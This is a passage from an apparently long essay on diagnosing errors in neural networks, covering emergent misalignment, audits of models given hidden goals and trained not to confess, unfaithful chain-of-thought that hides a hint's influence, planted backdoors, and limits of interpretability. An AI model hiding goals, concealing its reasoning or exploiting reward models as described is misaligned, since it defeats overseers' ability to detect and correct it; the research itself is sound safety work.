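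Nothing in the car advice mentions banks, so the cause was not obvious from the training data. Wang and colleagues looked for it among 2.1 million features from a sparse autoencoder. They put the same 44 questions to the model before and after the bad training, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then steered the model with each of these, which means adding a multiple s of the feature's direction d to the internal state:

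v′ = v + s · d

The most effective feature normally responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". When they added it to the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they subtracted it from the badly trained models, the malicious answers largely stopped. They limited the strength of the steering so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. Changing a mere by-product of the bad training would have left the behaviour as it was, so the results in both directions are evidence that the feature is a cause.

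Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. They propose that adopting a villain's voice makes bad car advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthened that voice and brought the rest of the villain's behaviour with it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such behaviour in the training text of four models whose weights are public. Adjusting single features inside the models made healthy ones misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones close to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. These stories are a likely origin of the misbehaviour, though only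 training a model without them would show whether they are needed.

The repair at OpenAI was simple. A little over a hundred examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the original fault had nothing to do with health. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so some of the original fault remained. Neither repair required knowing about the toxic persona, but knowing about it helped more with detection. The persona's feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Ordinary tests of behaviour found no misalignment until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

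Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could easily provoke it, and had a copy of the model from just before a short, narrow period of extra training. When Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning, Anthropic knew about the incident but had none of the other advantages, and it failed to establish where the biased reasoning came from.

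### Searching for a flaw that somebody has planted

To measure how well investigators can find a flaw without such advance knowledge, researchers plant one in a model. For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Its training texts described a fictional study that listed biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of the biases but not this one. It still added such verses about 85% of the time, which suggests that it had learned the general goal. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not mention them.

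Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside this model and found a feature for the biases described in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. When they presented the same sentences without the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. In one example, suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The hidden goal had evidently become part of how the model behaved as an assistant, even when the subject did not come up. But the researchers were explaining a flaw they already knew had been planted.

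In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested discovery on a larger scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them. In each trial, it could talk to the model being tested and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

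The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internal states. It had another model write many varied openings, let the model under investigation continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and passed the results to the investigator. Tools that read or changed internal states did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from sample conversations. Steering the model under investigation towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% overall.

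The internal tools sometimes produced the right clue, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not use them enough, could not pick out the clue from irrelevant material, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence, so the benchmark measures the tools and their user together. Results also seem to depend heavily on how the flaw arose, since the same tools worked on one kind of model and not on another. Developers who face a natural flaw do not know which kind of model they have.

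### Asking the model

The easiest way to investigate an error is to ask the model how it reached its answer. Reasoning models also write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it reveals what actually influenced the answer, but it is not always faithful. Claude's reasoning about job applicants never mentioned the race or gender that had changed its decisions, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation that relied on what its models had written during the security incidents.

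The standard test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful uses hints. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a user thinks the answer is D. If the model answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint presumably changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

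Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for influential hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, and higher for some other kinds of hint. These rates are imprecise because it is often debatable whether a passing reference to a hint acknowledges its influence. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

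It also matters whether people read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. The hint came up only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The count relies on keywords, so it includes reasoning that refers to the hint without admitting that it was decisive. Still, a user who sees only the final answer would usually learn nothing about the hint, while a developer who reads the reasoning would usually have a clue to follow.

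Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In one example, a hint makes the model skip options it had considered before, such as glaciers and grasslands, and go straight to the hinted answer. The written steps may still be how the model reached its answer, even though they omit the hint's influence. They give an engineer only a partial explanation, because she can see which step went wrong but not that a stray remark in the prompt caused it. She might then look for a gap in the model's knowledge of geography.

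*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests a way to find out more without looking at neurons. The model restarts its reasoning many times from different points, with and without sentences that the hint had encouraged. If the answers change only when the model restarts from before a certain sentence, that sentence was probably decisive. If they drift a little at every step, the hint was a slight bias whose effect built up gradually. Anthropic used the same logic in its experiments on Mythos 5, which restarted a run with one reminder added.

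Looking inside a model can also reveal made-up reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and its graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When it had to find the square root of 0.64 in another problem, it actually used the square root of 64. To confirm this difference, the researchers changed the suggested answer. The model's working on the cosine problem always changed to fit the suggestion, but it kept getting the square root problem right. Changing the suggested answer doesn't require access to the model's internals, so anyone who suspects a chatbot of flattery can try it.

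A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, point out that a monitor only needs the text to change noticeably when something is wrong, not to mirror the whole calculation. For example, some of OpenAI's models that had been rewarded for bad advice wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". An investigator can learn from such a remark but cannot conclude from its absence that nothing is wrong.

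### Do explanations help people notice errors?

Most people who rely on an AI system will never see its neurons. At best they get a simplified explanation, such as a picture with the important areas coloured in or a text with the important words highlighted. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether practice with such explanations helps people decide when to believe a system. Their 234 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They first judged each review without help, then saw the system's verdict with ten words highlighted and could change their answer.

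Some participants first practised finding faults in eight examples, where they corrected misleading highlights, said whether the verdict was right, and got immediate feedback. The researchers expected this to make people better at telling good advice from bad, but participants instead relied on the system less. Those who met its failures early in the practice tended to underestimate it afterwards. The design may have contributed, since the verdict was wrong in half of the practice examples. Participants seem to have learned that the system makes mistakes, but not how to tell which verdicts were wrong.

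Readers of Caruana's pneumonia model were better placed because they already knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of which words give away a fake hotel review. They were also reading the actual model, while the highlighted words came from LIME, a method that approximates an opaque model's behaviour near one example. An explanation seems to help most when the reader already has an idea of what a good reason would look like, which is least likely when the network has learned something no one expected.

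The explanation may also be wrong. In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), the philosophers Schuster and Boge point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to check it against. Researchers can compare several methods instead, but the methods may all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the supermarket till identifies an orange if it detects either the peel or the red net. One method covers the net alone, then the peel alone, and the till identifies the orange both times. Another method blurs each area instead and gets the same results. Both methods conclude that neither area matters, and miss that the till needs at least one of the two. Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to prove consistent across related cases before its agreement with others counts. In this example, a researcher could find the mistake by covering both areas at once, but only if it occurred to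 her that one might substitute for the other.

### How far can interpretability go?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027, which is now weeks away. AuditBench is a rough measure of progress toward that goal. In February 2026, its best tool still missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, with a fairly small model as the investigator.

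Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once shared the hope that the field would deliver highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, written soon after Amodei's essay, he argued against that hope. His team has since stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and now picks practical problems and measures whether a method helps to solve them. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on work at Anthropic in which simple steering had worked better than complicated methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead". Nanda still sees some use in the research, but doubts that it will ever give a deep and reliable account of what a model is thinking.

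The dispute revived on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to spread the idea that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now thinks it was largely a misreading. The textbook example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it detects a pointed V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. A neuron can also start responding to related things as it learns. One in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" as well, and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

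Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large model with public weights, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figure for GPT-2 XL, an old model, is about 70% in a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two results are not directly comparable, but he considers the work an important advance.

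Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Someone who looks hard enough for a theme that unites cats and cars may find one whether or not the network uses it. A fair test would be to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron, and the pool tables support Cammarata here. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also takes the older view, describing each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context.

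Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for Cammarata in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons describe a model's calculations as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders do, and used this to trace calculations through the neurons themselves. Attribution graphs had needed a replacement model, with corrections nobody could interpret, so tracing the original model would remove one source of error from a diagnosis.

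Even a complete list of what each neuron detects would not explain what the neurons do together. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous combination could involve many more than two. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden faults. It matters less to an engineer investigating a known failure, who can start with the neurons that were active when the model made the mistake and test them by changing them.

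## Are there failures that nobody could diagnose?

Anthropic never established why Claude Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, and nobody has isolated the cues from which networks recognise race in an X-ray. When people call such failures impossible to diagnose, they may mean that nobody has found the cause so far, that no human could grasp it, or that no feasible procedure could find it. These claims need different evidence. An unsuccessful search shows only that the cause is hard to find with present tools. For years, researchers thought the neuron that responded to cats and cars was a jumble, until Cammarata looked again and saw a pointed shape. Showing that no human could grasp a cause requires an argument from the limits of human minds, and showing that no feasible procedure could find it requires a mathematical proof.

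### More steps than anyone can follow

The argument from human limits usually starts with the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the elements that matter for judging its result, and essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which have too many steps for any group of people to check them all. On this definition, opacity depends on the knower, so a being with a far better memory might find the same simulation transparent. According to Facchini and Termine, technical researchers tend to assume instead that opacity belongs to the system itself.

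Large neural networks are essentially opaque to everyone by Humphreys's standard, which requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. Diagnosing an error requires much less. A technician who corrects a wrong price on a barcode till has followed almost none of the millions of operations it carries out to add up a basket of shopping. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting data, yet physicists understand temperature well because they have a concept that summarises what the molecules do.

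Other writers see the limit as less absolute. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) treats it as mostly a practical matter of weighing the benefit of the output against the effort of checking the steps. On that view, a company might reasonably spend months tracing a fatal error and no time on a trivial one.

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read them, and learning algorithms at a useful scale do not work the way people reason. The first two have nothing to do with the limits of the mind, since disclosure would remove the secrecy and people without the training can hire someone who has it. Only the third also affects the developers.

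Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which features of a network produce this remaining opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why an input leads to an output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from the training data. Søgaard takes a model that people understand, adds one typical feature of deep networks, and checks whether people still understand it. For example, adding bends to a formula does not make it opaque. Anyone can follow Søgaard's formula that returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Of the five features Søgaard examines, only size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and only step-by-step training, when the order of the examples affects the result, is enough to make it training-opaque.

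The order of the training photographs can change the finished till, even if it has only a single weight, for the red net. The weight starts at 0, and each photograph moves it halfway towards a target score, which is 1 for an orange and 0 for a grapefruit. If the orange comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the grapefruit comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Nobody can work out from the finished weight alone what happened during training. A developer who has stored the starting weight and the order can replay the training, so better records reduce this kind of opacity.

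Size matters less when the aim is to explain a single failure. Søgaard points out that most of us could not understand a decision tree with millions of branches. But a balanced tree with a million endpoints applies only about 20 yes-or-no tests to any one case, so an engineer can trace a wrong answer by hand. A neural network is harder to trace because a large part of it can contribute to every answer.

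Florian Boge distinguishes differently, in a way Søgaard also discusses, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what the network has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. For example, the supermarket's engineers could replay every step of training and still not realise that the network had learned to look for red nets. Boge also claims that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, but Søgaard doubts this because people say much the same of other learning methods.

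None of these definitions identifies a failure whose cause is beyond human understanding. They show that nobody can know everything about a large network, and that finding the cause of an error may require concepts people do not yet have.

### Dyson's third law

The historian of science George Dyson makes a much bolder claim in Brockman's collection, which also contains Pearl's essay. His "third law" is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated for people to understand. If this were proven, nobody could fully diagnose an intelligent machine.

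Dyson's law is a slogan, because it does not define "complicated", "intelligent" or "understand", and without definitions there is nothing to prove. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, gives an example that shows why the definitions matter. AlphaZero is a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the whole network can be reproduced from the rules of the games, the training procedure and a random seed. AlphaZero is therefore simple if complexity means the length of this recipe, but very complicated if it means the number of weights, and Dyson's law does not specify which measure to use.

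Dyson's law also ignores partial understanding. Researchers worked out why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts about names it only partly recognizes, even though they did not understand most of the model. Dyson may still be right empirically, since nobody has built a program that can converse on any subject and is also easy to understand in full.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

The most relevant impossibility theorem in computer science seems to be Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns what programs do rather than how their text is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

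No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print "goblin". If one existed, we could take any program, suppress its output, add an instruction to print "goblin" when it finishes, and use the method to determine whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

This proof depends on programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory. An ordinary image network performs a fixed number of operations on each image and then stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. For example, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Trying them all would answer any question about the network's outputs. No computer could finish, but that is a limit of time, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

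A language model that works in a loop and stores notes in files is more like a general program. Rice's theorem can apply to it if we imagine unlimited time and storage, but a limit on both makes the problem finite again. The theorem also covers ordinary software, and programmers still find bugs. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but nobody needs such a method to find out what went wrong in a particular program.

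### The search for the smallest circuit

The more relevant question is how long a search takes. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied searches for circuits, which are groups of neurons that account for a behaviour. In a typical version, an engineer looks for a circuit of limited size, such as ten neurons at most, that gives the same output as the full network on one input when the rest of the network is removed.

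Checking whether a proposed circuit matches the network on one input takes a single run, but a network of only 100 neurons has about 17 trillion groups of ten to check. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, would also solve thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because checking even one candidate then involves all the inputs.

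A faster method is to delete neurons one at a time and restore any whose removal changes the answer, but the result can depend on the order. Suppose a network mistakes a grapefruit for an orange if neuron A is active, or if B, C and D are all active, and that all four are active now. An engineer who starts by deleting B ends up with A alone. If she starts with A, she ends up with B, C and D, none of which she can remove without changing the answer. The two circuits have no neuron in common, and each can produce the error by itself, so disabling only one would not fix it.

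A method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 works much this way. Adolfi and colleagues think their results help explain why such methods often disagree and why a circuit that matches the network on the test examples may fail on others.

Some easier questions can be answered quickly. Engineers can find neurons that respond to every picture in one set and none in another, and the supermarket's staff might find the units for red mesh this way. Engineers can also find a circuit that reproduces the error, along with one neuron that the circuit needs to do so. Suppose they put 1,000 neurons in order and delete the first 500. If the error remains, they delete more, and if it disappears, they restore some. After about ten rounds, each halving the range left to search, they find a neuron whose deletion ends the error, with the earlier ones already gone. The remaining circuit may still contain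 many useless neurons, but the engineers know where to start a repair.

If only a few neurons are suspected of causing a failure, researchers can also test whether one can take over from another. A computer can try all 1,024 combinations of ten neurons in moments, but fifty neurons have more than a quadrillion combinations.

"Intractable in the worst case" means that no fast method works on every possible network, but a given network may not be one of the difficult cases. Satisfiability problems, which ask whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions, are hard in the same sense, yet programs solve very large ones. Those programs might also help find a circuit that reproduces one output, because that search can be turned into a satisfiability problem. Training may also produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept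 this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

The results are discouraging for anyone who wants an automatic procedure guaranteed to find the smallest complete explanation of any behaviour, but less so for an investigator who has a single failure and a good guess at its cause. Lindsey and colleagues did not need the smallest circuit to learn why a model invented facts, and someone who only wants to know where an error will recur does not need it either.

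Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can deliberately plant flaws in a network that no efficient test can find. A buyer who suspects such a flaw would need evidence of how the network was made, not only the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center hopes to overcome limits of this kind by watching the training process and recording new structure as it appears in the weights.

### Errors from patterns people cannot see

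Adversarial examples are a good test of the claim that some causes are beyond human grasp. Changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to notice can make a network label it a dog. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a score adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then moving every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 1. But this doesn't explain why a network would have such weights.

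Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain faint patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs but that people cannot see. Training a network favours any pattern that improves its answers, so the network uses these patterns as well as ears and tails. An attacker can therefore fool the network by changing the faint patterns and leaving the ears alone.

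To test this, they altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that anyone would call a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network was right about 63% of the time, while guessing among the ten categories would have been right 10% of the time. It must have learned something from the altered pictures that also helps to classify ordinary ones.

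The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses this result in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) and asks whether the patterns are genuine features of the world that people miss, or artefacts of the way networks process images. Even an artefact can be useful for prediction. A lens flare, for example, is not part of the scene, but it shows roughly where the sun was. Scientists could learn from the patterns if they are genuine, but if they are artefacts, people have to find out when they are safe to use, as they did with artefacts of other instruments.

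The question is still open. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran responded to Ilyas and colleagues by constructing adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples seem to be plain bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues reported that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, which suggests that the patterns depend partly on the training method. A more recent proposal is that superposition causes adversarial examples, because a small change to one concept could disturb another that shares its neurons. That explanation would be somewhat less convincing if Cammarata is right that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts.

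People's inability to see the patterns does not rule out diagnosis. People cannot see infrared light either, but they can measure it and predict what it will do. Ilyas and colleagues isolated the faint patterns well enough to train a network on them, and made a network more resistant by removing many of them from its training pictures. They learned something about the origin and repair of the errors without being able to say what the patterns looked like. So far, then, people have been able to grasp the causes of these errors even though they cannot perceive the patterns.

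### Does every striking behaviour have a reason?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the most hopeful position, suggesting that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

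The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that turn every string of 3n zeros and ones into a different string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and if the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore

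(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect 1,024 of the outputs to end in ten zeros. The probability that none do is less than 1 in 10^440. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the final zeros into ones.

The centre conjectures that there is always such a reason, though it may be less obvious. More exactly, it proposes that there is a fast program that checks a circuit using a hint. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would imply that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof, which the centre does not believe. At 99%, the hint only has to point out some structure that makes the coincidence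 plausible.

A trained network is also an outrageous coincidence in this sense, because it performs far better than a network with random weights. The centre hopes to find the structure that explains this performance and use it to estimate how often the network will fail, including in ways that no test has revealed.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes progress on networks that have not yet been trained. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The new method calculates the average from the weights, without running the network. For example, if a single unit replaces negative numbers with zero, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently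 than sampling* (2026) explains that the full method carries an estimate of the spread of values from each layer to the next.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Sampling a million runs is nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million runs, but with the same amount of computing, the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. So far, this works only for networks with random weights. Training creates the kind of special structure that the method ignores, and the Alignment Research Center expects trained networks to be much more difficult to handle.

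In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of the centre's researchers acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Refuting it would require showing that every fast checker misses some circuit with the property. One commenter argued that nobody could ever show this, because a proof that a family of circuits has the property could serve as the hint. The researcher replied that a proof might show that such circuits exist without identifying any of them.

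Another critic in the discussion thinks that some mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the calculation that confirms them. The Alignment Research Center answers that it expects explanations only for coincidences too extreme to arise by chance, and that an explanation can be a plausible argument short of a proof. When it experimented with small circuits that had the property, it could immediately see the structure responsible. Nobody knows whether this holds for large circuits. One researcher, writing personally in the centre's overview of its work, admits that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

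Even if the conjecture is true, it does not guarantee a diagnosis, because it implies only that a short hint exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center also does not look for explanations that humans can understand, because it does not think it is safe to assume that the important structures will be understandable. A computer might use an explanation that humans cannot understand to warn of a failure, but its operators would still not know the cause.

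The principle also doesn't cover unsurprising errors. Suppose the supermarket till records ten yes-or-no facts about each sale, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination has a 1% chance of confusing the network for no particular reason. We should then expect about ten combinations to confuse it, so finding that many is not a coincidence that needs explaining. The loaf that the till charged as a coconut may be one of these errors. Engineers could record every multiplication that led to the wrong answer, and perhaps find that a different random seed would have avoided it, but the full calculation might be the shortest explanation of the error.

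## Can a good track record stand in for an explanation?

If an error has no explanation shorter than the calculation that produced it, people have to decide without an explanation whether to rely on the system. They usually go by how often it has been right, which is how most of us judge a thermometer or a painkiller. Several philosophers think a good track record is a sound basis for relying on opaque systems, and that demanding explanations is partly a mistake.

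### Reliable processes

Reliabilism is the view that a belief can be justified because the process behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain that process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker needs to know whether the machine is reliable, but not how it works.

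Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations and call their version computational reliabilism. Scientists may believe a simulation's results, on this view, if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- Tests show that the program solves the intended equations and that its results match measurements.
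- Differently built models give the same result. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic among individual Italians with another that divided the population into small areas.
- The methods in the program have worked before, and programmers have dropped the ones that failed.
- Experts in the subject have helped to build and judge it.

Each kind of evidence has to be reliable too. If a faulty random number generator supplies a simulation's starting values, the results may be worthless even though the rest of the program is sound. Durán and Formanek therefore ask researchers to justify each method they use, but admit that they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends. That seems tolerable, because explanations have to stop somewhere too. A technician who reads the code of a barcode till, for example, still trusts the processor to add correctly.

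Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that reliability depends on more than past results. The main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everybody else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still holds that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any accepted theory of them.

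This makes reliabilism more plausible, but it also concedes that judging a system can take more than a record of its right and wrong answers. Durán rejects the network because of what we know about crime, and doctors relied on the same kind of knowledge when they recognized that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. This is knowledge of the subject matter rather than of the network's inner workings.

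### One grave error

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started this debate, objects that reliabilists count errors without considering how serious they are. Suppose a face recognition program correctly identifies hundreds of suspects, then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks one such error can be enough for us to stop considering the program reliable.

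In reply, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) sorts such errors by the three sources Pearl lists. Some are bad luck, such as a one-off hardware fault. If the same grave error comes back when an investigator reruns the program under similar conditions, it was probably not chance. Other errors occur because conditions have changed. When people began to wear masks in the pandemic, for example, users of face recognition should have suspended their trust in it until the masks came off or the developers had adapted the program. The third source is the method itself. If it is wrong and a better one is available, users should switch.

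Sometimes nobody has thought of a needed check. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because the prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. For such cases, Durán relies on doctors and other outsiders to question the result.

These replies are sensible, but most require some diagnosis. A user has to know that masks caused the errors before deciding to wait until people take them off. Running the program again is also of limited help. A network that always picks the highest score will repeat its mistake, which rules out a passing fault but does not show whether the network fails on one odd photograph or a whole class of them. One of the article's reviewers pointed out that some runs cannot be repeated. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up shortly after launch in 1996 because software from the Ariane 4 could not store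 the new rocket's higher velocity. Durán rightly answers that the engineers had relied on the wrong evidence of reliability, but we know this because investigators found the line of code responsible.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) lists opacity about errors among the three major problems for the theory. Durán accepts that the proposed conditions will probably not cover every case, and replies that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. That reply seems right but incomplete. One terrible error does not prove that a system is worse than the alternative, but it gives people reason to ask how many more there will be, and the past success rate is not much help in answering that.

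### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The most familiar argument for relying on results comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. In London's view, much of medicine is like this. Doctors know from randomized trials that a treatment helps, often without a theory that would predict it. London sees no reason to demand more of a program that reads scans than of a drug.

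Relying on a convincing mechanism can even be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often. Relying on human judgement instead isn't safe either. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

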